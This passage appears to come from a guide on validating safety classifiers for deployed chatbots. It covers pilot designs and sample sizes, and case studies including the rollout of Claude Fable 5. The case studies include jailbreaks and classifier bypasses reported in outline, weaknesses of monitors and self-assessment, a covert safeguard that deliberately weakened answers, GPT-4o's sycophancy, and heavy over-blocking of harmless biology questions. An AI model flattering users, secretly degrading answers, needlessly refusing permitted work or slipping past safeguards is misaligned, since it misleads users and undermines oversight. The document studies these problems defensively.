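Randomly assigning each customer to the protected or unprotected version is usually the best design, because the two groups then differ only by chance. Each customer has to stay in one group. If the bank assigned each chat separately, a blocked fraudster could open a new chat and get the unprotected version.

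*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare a new WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women in India with an older one. The researchers followed about 30,000 users for 14 days each. Almost four in five never sent a substantive message, but the researchers counted them as zeros. This matters because a version that drives people away can look good among those who remain. Users of the new assistant sent 1.57 times as many messages, but Jha and colleagues say this does not establish better knowledge or health. In an overlay pilot, more messages could be a bad sign, since blocked customers often have to ask again.

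The main remaining bias in this design comes from contact between the groups. If a blocked fraudster borrows a friend's account in the comparison group, the harm moves to that group and the overlay looks more effective than it is. The overlay looks less effective than it is if fraudsters in both groups hear about it and stop trying.

Random assignment by organisation reduces such contact. A supplier that serves 40 banks could switch on the overlay at 20 of them. With so few units, however, the groups may differ considerably by chance, and the design effect reduces the effective sample size. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians, and at one clinic 329 patients saw clinicians who had the tool while only 24 saw clinicians who didn't. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure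 were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which would mean no effect.

In a staggered introduction, or "stepped wedge", groups get the overlay at different times, in random order, until everyone has it. Most groups lack the overlay early on and most have it later, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (Prost, Binik and colleagues, 2015) describes a Zambian study of HIV treatment during which the threshold for starting treatment changed. It also reports that some teams were tempted to adjust the intervention during the trial. Software teams will be tempted too, so the last group may get a different overlay from the first. The analysis should compare groups within the same month, and the team should record every update.

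A before-and-after comparison is the easiest design to run, but it gives the weakest evidence. If a wave of text-message scams ends in the week the bank switches on the overlay, the improvement will look like an effect of the overlay. Prost and colleagues point out that an organisation already committed to a phased rollout can get much better evidence by randomising the rollout order.

### The objection to withholding protection

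If the bank believes that the overlay prevents fraud, it seems wrong to leave some customers' chats without it for an experiment. The objection is stronger here than in a drug trial, where the untreated patients have agreed to take part, because the victim of a fraud script may not even be a customer of the bank.

A common reply is that a staggered (stepped wedge) introduction eventually gives everyone the safety layer. Of 31 stepped wedge trials that Prost and colleagues examined, 13 used this justification. Prost and colleagues reject it because nobody has explained why delaying an effective treatment is acceptable if withholding it is wrong. Some users will also leave before they receive the safety layer.

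They argue that a trial needs equipoise, meaning uncertainty about whether people are better off with the intervention. This uncertainty can exist even if everyone expects some benefit, because its size, the side effects or the performance in a particular setting may be unknown. The bank's overlay seems to meet this condition. It caught most harmful exchanges in the labelled test, but nobody knows how many blocked fraudsters will succeed on a second attempt, or how many blocked scam victims will fail to get help. The bank also can't review every customer's flags from the first day, so some customers have to wait anyway, and a random draw is a fair way to choose them.

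The bank should still estimate how much harm the delay would allow. If there are 100 harmful exchanges a month, the half of customers who wait for the overlay would have about 50 of them. If the overlay would prevent 60% of those, each month of delay means about 30 more harmful exchanges. The bank's fraud department may accept that for one month but not for six.

A pilot of an overlay meant to prevent help with biological weapons should leave no group unprotected. The deployer can compare two versions of the overlay or two thresholds. It can also randomise another part of the product and keep the safeguard on for everyone, as a mental-health trial described below did.

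### How many conversations a pilot needs

The usual calculation assumes a 5% significance level and 80% power. If the overlay makes no difference, the test has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. If the difference is real and as large as assumed, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. For two equal groups with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

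For a rise in refusals from 1.0% to 1.1%, this is

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.01088) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

The last column of the table shows how long the bank would need with a tenth of its customers (20,000 chats a month) in each group.

| Change to detect | Conversations per group | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 8 |
| Refusals rise from 1.0% to 1.3% | 20,000 | 1 |
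| Harm falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 24 |
| Harm falls from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 61,000 | 3 |

Halving a rare harm is hard to detect because nearly all conversations are harmless. Among the 940,000 conversations in the third row, the test compares about 47 harmful ones with about 24. Real pilots need more conversations than the table lists, because reviewers miss some harmful replies and some customers appear more than once.

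Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial of 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Hospital admissions and deaths were much rarer, and later simulations indicated that detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. The tool had improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but the trial couldn't show whether it had prevented serious harm.

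The bank can already tell from its log which refusals came from the overlay, so it needs the comparison group mainly for outcomes that the log doesn't link to the overlay, such as customers leaving or phoning. If the overlay also runs in shadow for the comparison group, the validator can compare only the customers whose chats the overlay flagged in each group, since the others should have had almost the same experience. With 300 flagged customers per group, the test could detect a rise from 40% to 52% in the share who phone the bank afterwards.

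Reviewers can also follow people whose harmful requests the overlay blocked and count how many later get a harmful reply. A pilot with a tenth of the customers would include only about nine such people in a month. If three of them got a harmful reply, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 65%.

A pilot of this size can therefore reveal common complaints and show that the overlay works in production, that staff can handle its flags, and that it doesn't cause a large rise in refusals. It is too small to show that the overlay reduces a rare harm or treats small groups of customers fairly. Even with no serious incidents in 20,000 chats, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 6,700 chats, or 30 incidents a month once all customers have the overlay.

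### A trial of a mental-health app

*Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a small two-week trial with unusually thorough checks on its guardrails. The researchers worked for Woebot Health, whose app guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In October 2023 they randomly assigned 81 adults to a version of the app with generative AI and 79 to a version with prewritten replies.

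In the generative version, a classifier checked every message for signs that the user might harm themselves or others. If it found any, the system offered helplines instead of passing the message to the language model. Another classifier redirected off-topic messages. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and further filters checked its replies. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented people, each with a life situation, a mood and three negative thoughts, and saw no violations.

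After the trial, two team members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. They found no violations of the predefined rules but noted four undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, the app told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The paper counts all four as passes but later calls the Spanish replies guardrail breaks, so the 100% success rate depends heavily on how a violation is defined.

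If the replies were independent, the violation rate would be below about 0.14% by the rule of three. But they came from only 81 people, so up to 3.7% of similar users could still encounter a violation. The trial also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so it provides little evidence about the users who most need protection.

The trial also doesn't show how much the guardrails helped. Both groups had the classifier for self-harm, which was ethically right, and nobody used the generative version without its other guardrails. The language model might have followed the rules without them. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing layers one at a time in future research. The review covered only the app's replies, so it couldn't show how many worrying messages the classifier missed. The company's own staff did the review, and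 an outside team should have repeated at least part of it.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) provides a better model for stopping rules. One hundred patients described their symptoms to Google's medical chatbot before a clinic appointment, while a doctor watched each chat live. The doctor had to step in if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the chatbot seriously distressed the patient, its conversation could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of these happened, but with 100 patients the true rate of such events could still be almost 3%. The doctors also corrected the chatbot's mistakes with the patient afterwards. The study supports a larger supervised trial, but not unsupervised use.

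### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot for questions about public services went through a much longer series of pilots. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how the Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, started with a dozen users and then invited 1,000. Nearly 70% of users in that 2023 test found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), but the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website.

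Testers' attacks also exposed problems that the team didn't think it could solve by changing the model's instructions. In July 2024 it decided to add a check on each finished answer. *Output guardrails* (2024), the record of that decision, says the team chose a single check by one language model partly to meet the date of the next pilot. The team planned to measure false positives in live use and considered missed cases acceptable in a closed pilot. That is defensible for a chatbot that explains tax rules to invited users, but it would not be for one that talks to people in crisis. The chatbot now also has a guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

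The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. The team counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot and reports that the guardrails stopped them all. This is good evidence that the guardrails stop casual attempts, but weak evidence that they stop skilled ones, since testers of Anthropic's overlays found a serious vulnerability only once in about 50,000 to 200,000 queries. The count also excludes any attempts that nobody recognised.

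The published results don't include the false positive rate that the team set out to measure. The chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope, but the other 12% may go unanswered because of guardrails, unclear questions or gaps in the guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The team credits both its own work and better underlying models, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

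In the second pilot, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. These percentages appear to come from 45 survey responses, so the 95% interval for the 73% runs from 59% to 84%. Most of the 641 users didn't respond, and people who had given up on the chatbot were probably less likely to respond.

The pilots were more useful for finding things to fix. Some people got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so the team made the chatbot ask for clarification. Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer and were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. They also liked seeing the answer appear as the model wrote it, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails to offer this.

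The government then made the chatbot available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without announcing it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, and performance matched that in the latest pilot. An unannounced launch is a sensible intermediate stage because it limits the number of users without selecting volunteers. Giving access to a random half of the app's users would have taken little extra effort and provided a comparison group.

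### When users like the wrong thing

Favourable user ratings misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The results suggested people liked it, and the offline tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions.

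The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April something was clearly wrong, and the next day OpenAI began returning users to the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced the same wrong result, with more statistical confidence. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so the trial partly measured whether the model had learned to please people. The company has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even if user tests look good.

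A pilot of an overlay has an even more basic problem with ratings, because a fraudster who gets a working script will probably rate it highly. Innocent users can also prefer the wrong outcome. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, false answers and refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised the false answers were less accurate. Explaining the refusals helped only when refusals were infrequent. These refusals concerned a lack of knowledge, not safety, but blocked customers probably feel much the same. An overlay that never acted could therefore get better ratings than one that worked. The bank should use ratings to find badly worded fallback messages and never as evidence of safety.

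### A model protocol for the bank

The bank and the validator should agree on the protocol and date it before the pilot starts. The numbers below are invented but follow from the bank's traffic and acceptance thresholds.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | Logged-in personal customers who chat in English, assigned at random, with joint account holders in the same group |
| First stage | One month. The overlay acts for 10% of customers and runs in shadow for another 10% |
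| Exclusions | Customers with an open fraud case or registered as vulnerable, whom the bank adds under closer supervision in the second stage |
| Primary outcome for harm | Harmful replies per 10,000 chats in each group, including those that customers get after a block |
| Primary outcome for cost to users | Share of harmless chats that the overlay blocks, at most 0.3% |
| Other outcomes | Customers who rephrase, leave, phone, complain or lose money within seven days |
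| Subgroup checks | Scam victims, customers over 70, and people who write in a second language |
| Immediate stop | A customer loses money after the overlay blocked a request for help, anyone finds a repeatable way to get scam scripts, or exchanges go unchecked for five minutes |
| Stop and investigate | 25 wrong blocks in a week |
| Outside review | A fraud specialist, a statistician and a customer advocate, none of them from the product team |

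To measure harm, a separate grader should search every chat in both groups the same way, whether or not it was flagged, and human reviewers should confirm what the grader finds. The bank should first remove fallback messages from the transcripts, because they would show reviewers which group each chat came from.

At the 0.3% limit, the overlay would wrongly block about 14 chats a week in the first stage. The weekly count would reach 25 by chance only about one week in 200, so a stop at that level is unlikely to be a false alarm. If the overlay blocks too much, the bank can return it to shadow mode, but if harmful replies get through, the bank should switch the chatbot to fixed answers.

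The outside reviewers should see the results every week, but the bank shouldn't end the pilot early even if the overlay seems to be succeeding. Testing for a benefit at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false success from 5% to about 14%. The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, but the trial had no rule for stopping early because of success.

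Subgroup results need similar caution, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false finding. In the first stage, only about 20 pilot customers would report a scam. That is too few for statistical analysis, so reviewers should read the chat from each case.

The bank can move to the second stage if no stop remains unresolved, the rate of wrong blocks is within its limit, and reviewers have handled every flag within one working day without exceeding their seven hours. The outside reviewers must also have read a sample of blocked and unblocked chats. Unlike OpenAI's testers, any outside reviewer can delay the next stage because of something in those transcripts, even if every number looks good, and the product team can't overrule them.

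In the second stage, the overlay acts for half of the customers for a month, giving about 100,000 chats per group. That is enough to detect a 60% fall in harm even if the reviewers find only 80% of the harmful replies, provided the design effect is no more than 1.3. The remaining customers get the overlay if harm has fallen significantly and wrong blocks stay within their limits. If harm has fallen by less than the test can detect, the outside reviewers have to decide whether another month's evidence justifies leaving half of the customers' chats unprotected.

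## Records of overlays in wide use

Full rollout exposes an overlay to subjects, attackers and critics that no pilot included. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and withdrew three days later, is an unusually well-documented example of what can happen. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic's own publications.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 adds classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. For companies that used Fable 5 through their own software, the default was to block flagged requests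 without providing a substitute answer.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries flagged in the company's December shadow run, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

The flags were also spread unevenly across subjects, which the average does not show. Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, whose author is unnamed, reports a launch-week test of Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology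 and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could be chance. But 15 blocks out of 15 imply a true block rate of at least 78% on questions like these.

Whether these blocks were errors depends on the policy. If the rule was to reroute nearly all biology, the classifier worked as intended and users were objecting to the rule. The system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, gives a very different impression, but its test of harmless but sensitive requests counted refusals, not reroutes, and covered the 16 areas of the company's usage policy, not ordinary schoolwork. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of those requests without a system prompt and 0.49% with the one used on Anthropic's website.

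### The hidden safeguard

Another classifier covered the development of leading AI models, including the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic was worried about helping competitors build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. In the first version, Fable 5 gave users doing this work deliberately weaker answers without telling them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the limits in the 319-page system card and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives. By 11 June the system card described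 an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

The low flag rate doesn't resolve the objection to hidden safeguards. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard limited the answer, so users have reason to doubt even answers the safeguard didn't affect. Users can't appeal a block they don't know about, and an outside validator can't count these blocks from the replies.

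### Suspension and return

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order under its export-control powers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

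The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details, so the public knows the Amazon report mainly through Anthropic's description.

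Anthropic considered the bypass too minor to justify a recall. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases.

If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But outsiders could not easily judge in June whether the safeguards had failed, because Anthropic had not yet published its detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list, published after the model returned, has four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual uses" (those that serve both attackers and defenders), and benign uses. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is a low-risk dual use, which the classifiers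 block only in part.

By that standard the Amazon finding was minor, and it would also get the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Both standards seem reasonable, but Anthropic wrote them after the dispute, and applying them would have settled it in the company's favour. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an earlier, smaller dispute of the same kind, in which a hacker claimed a bypass shortly after the launch and Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

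The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This figure is the sensitivity for one known technique, and Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, although many more people use Fable 5 to write code than to try to break into computers.

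### Narrower rules and newer models

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. Its staff had rewritten the rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and produced new training data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests. Users should notice the change mostly on health and school questions, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

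A classifier that was worse at detecting harm would also cause fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish either version's sensitivity.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a new base model and new rules. The rules allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Because the model was more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, so the classifiers block more requests that are probably harmless. Even so, Anthropic expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5 has. By November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, so users had seen three base models in about five months.

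### What outsiders tested

The table lists the main outside tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic published them. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |
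| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that exploited a browser flaw, after five days' work to adapt it to the launch version |
| CAISI | The safeguards before and after the suspension | "Extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's summary |

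Anthropic's launch post cites a bounty in which testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, they spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8. The 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 are consistent with a success rate of up to 1 in 670. Bounty participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The British institute's findings appear in its own words, with a warning that the hours it needed don't measure how robust the safeguards are. CAISI's verdict is only paraphrased, without figures.

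Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model. Anthropic classes those pieces as permitted help and expects that weaker models could have produced them too. An overlay that judges one conversation at a time can hardly prevent this, so a deployer also needs to look for patterns across conversations.

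Anthropic did not publish the error rates that matter most to users. Its posts at the launch, at the return and in August don't give the share of harmless exchanges that the classifiers flagged, the share of flags that were correct, or the share of real harmful requests that got through. The September system card does chart how many harmful test examples the classifiers caught (essentially all) and how much defensive coding work they blocked. But that coding work came from sessions by users of two older models, and a language model labeled which sessions were purely defensive.

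Anthropic could probably estimate the missing rates. It retains all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so it could have people label a random sample and publish the estimates with confidence intervals.

### Benchmarks of two models under one name

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5's capabilities because some of its answers came from Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log and not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how the testers dealt with this.

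Artificial Analysis, which compares models, kept the substitute answers, about 8% of the total, and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a standard set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. In Vals AI's ranking, Fable 5 placed 2nd under the first method and 94th under the second.

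Both scores are valid. The higher one describes performance for customers with the fallback on, and the lower one describes performance for companies that never set one up. Neither measures the base model alone, because outsiders had no access to a version without the classifiers. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself (a 22.8% pass rate) from those that switched to Opus 4.8 (17.6%). But the classifiers determine which tasks fall into each group, so the gap doesn't measure how much switching lowers the pass rate.

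Monitoring also prevented some testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its reasoning puzzles secret, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days.

### The case for a broad first version

Anthropic argues that blocking almost all biology requests let people in other fields use Fable 5 during the weeks or months it would otherwise have had to hold the model back to refine the classifiers. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and people who plan it can make their requests look like ordinary research. A wide margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches requests that are probably harmless. An answer from Opus 4.8 is also much better than a refusal.

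Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the model wouldn't help researchers who apply AI to cancer. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which he said would widen the gap in power.

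Anthropic's argument is convincing for biology, because the harm would be irreversible and users affected by the safeguard still had the model they had used the day before. The August update suggests that most of the early biology fallbacks were avoidable, but only after two months of work. The argument doesn't justify hiding a safeguard or withholding error rates, which should be easier to disclose for a company that deliberately accepts many false positives than for most others.

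### What earlier tests could have revealed

Anthropic knew about the biology blocks because it had chosen them. Its customers could also have known if the system card's test on harmless requests had included school science and counted reroutes, since fifteen questions were enough to show the problem.

A readiness review like the bank's requires a fallback message and a way to appeal, so it would have caught the hidden safeguard. A pilot that included AI researchers would probably have produced the same outcry among fewer people. The rise in false alarms on coding in July is the kind of problem a shadow run measures within days.

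More attacks by testers before the launch would not have prevented the dispute over the Amazon report, because testers had already found narrow bypasses and Anthropic had said publicly that it expected more. Anthropic needed a written standard, agreed with the government beforehand, for how serious a bypass had to be before anyone withdrew the model.

None of these tests could have predicted the export-control order on Fable 5. Companies that had built products on the model lost access within hours, however good their own safety layers were. A deployer that rents its base model should therefore have a second one ready that the validator has already tested with the overlay, and should rehearse the switch.

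### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

Anthropic's record contains many flag rates but little about misses. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for misses in real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, so this is largely a company's audit of its own product. The conversations are too sensitive to publish, so others cannot check them.

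Ash has two layers of protection. Its developers trained the model to recognise a risk of suicide or self-harm and to offer crisis resources such as the American 988 hotline. The second layer is a separate classifier that reads only the user's messages. Like Anthropic's overlay, it works in two stages, and if the second stage confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

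The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to research. A language model labelled each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the model found signs but the classifier hadn't, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
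|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the grader needed to count as a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from the model either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 real cases, and the model caught 77 of them. In one conversation, a user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag it, but the model interpreted the code correctly and offered help. These results are good evidence for having two layers that work differently. They also mean the classifier's results would look much worse with a base model that was worse at recognising risk.

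Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 divided by the 800 conversations that the grader flagged. That denominator is too large, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. Their own definition, failures among the cases that clinicians confirmed, would give 3 out of 80, or 3.8%. That overstates the failure rate, because the 80 include only cases that the classifier missed. If all 456 of the classifier's catches were real, the system failed in 3 of 536 cases, or 0.56%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.6%. On the same assumption, the classifier alone had a sensitivity of 85%. Its sensitivity was lower if some of the catches were false alarms.

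All these rates leave out any cases the grader missed. Nobody read any of the 19,200 conversations that scored below its threshold, so the true number of failures could be higher, as the researchers acknowledge. If psychologists had read a random 1,000 of them and found no failures, the rule of three would have given a 95% upper bound of about 58 missed cases.

The researchers used a stricter threshold in December, so the fall from three failures to none doesn't show that Ash improved. One run of the grader was no longer enough to send a borderline conversation to the psychologists, as it had been in September. All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts, and the researchers describe them as edge cases. In one, the user promised to contact someone but got no hotline number. Reviewers from outside the company should judge such cases.

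The audit didn't measure false positives, since nobody checked the 456 cases the classifier flagged. It also couldn't show whether people used the resources they received. But finding the 80 misses required reading only 344 conversations, and any deployer with a grader and a few specialists could run a similar audit every few months.

### Monitoring after rollout

A deployer can also have a model check every conversation soon after it happens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Fable 5. After each reply, the system prompts the same model to assess the conversation. The assessment identifies any harm, records whether the model refused, and includes an urgency score for human reviewers. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

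At a false positive rate of 1%, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. An attack that gets the model to treat a request as harmless may also affect its assessment. Still, since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

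A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for an overlay that blocks people, but here false positives create extra work for reviewers instead. With the bank's 200,000 chats a month, of which 100 are harmful, the method would produce about 78 correct flags and 2,000 false ones. Reading them all at six minutes each would take over 200 hours, about three times as long as reviewing the overlay's own flags. The bank would have to start with the most urgent cases and read only a random sample of the rest.

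The bank should combine this with other checks, because each covers only part of the problem. A monthly random sample of chats that neither the overlay nor the self-assessment flagged gives an upper limit on what both missed. Rerunning the labelled harmful cases each month shows whether the overlay itself has changed. Complaints and fraud reports can reveal kinds of harm nobody thought to include, so the bank should trace each one back to the chat.

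### When to revalidate

Few changes require repeating the whole validation. The table shows what the bank should repeat after each kind of change and what it can keep.

| Change | What to repeat | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | The labelled test on the whole system with the overlay on and off, attacks, and a shadow run | The test messages, policy and labels, and the overlay's own scores if it reads only text |
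| New fallback model | A test of what the fallback answers when it receives the flagged requests | Everything about which exchanges the overlay flags |
| New threshold | Error rates, recalculated from stored scores and confirmed on fresh cases, and attacks if the overlay will now flag less | The labels and the readiness review |
| New rules | Labels for every case that the change affects, then the labelled test, attacks and a shadow run | Cases that the change doesn't affect |
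| Shifted traffic | The random sample and the false positive rate, with new harmful cases for any new subject | Attack results for unchanged subjects |
| Serious incident | Attacks of the same kind, the labelled test and the false positive rate | The rest, unless the cause was a fault in the software |

A change of rules can make old results misleading even if the overlay's decisions stay the same. When Anthropic decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, flags on those searches became false positives. A validator who kept the old labels would have reported lower sensitivity for a classifier that matched the new rules perfectly.

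Test sets also become less useful over time, but replacing some cases means new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test and added seven, then ran the new set on Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and two other models. Running the old system on the new test takes little extra effort and makes it possible to tell a change in the overlay from a change in the test.

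For most changes, the easiest useful test is to run the old and new overlays side by side on the same live traffic, with only the old one acting. Reviewers then read only the chats on which the two disagree. The bank has about 50,000 chats a week. If the new version flags an extra 0.1% of them and drops none of the old flags, reviewers have 50 chats to read, which takes five hours. Flags that the new version drops matter just as much, because if any prove harmful, the bank would no longer catch them. Anthropic could have made its August announcement far more informative by reporting how many of a random sample of the dropped biology flags experts considered dangerous.

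Traffic can shift without notice, so the bank needs a numerical trigger. It should investigate if the weekly flag count falls outside the shadow run's usual range of 125 to 175 two weeks in a row, which would happen by chance perhaps once in a decade. It should also take new samples before adding a language, product or customer group.

After a serious incident, the validator should first reproduce the failure on the old version, since otherwise a successful test of the repair means little. People who haven't seen the repair should then write new variants of the attack. The validator should also measure the false positive rate again before the repaired version goes live for everyone, as Anthropic's July classifier shows.

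A deployer may not learn that the safeguards have changed. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times between the launch and 7 August without renaming the model, so a bank that had fixed the model version would still have had a different system after each change. The bank's contract should require notice of such changes. Its daily test with fixed prompts should include a few harmless questions close to the blocked subjects, because the answers to those questions changed most.
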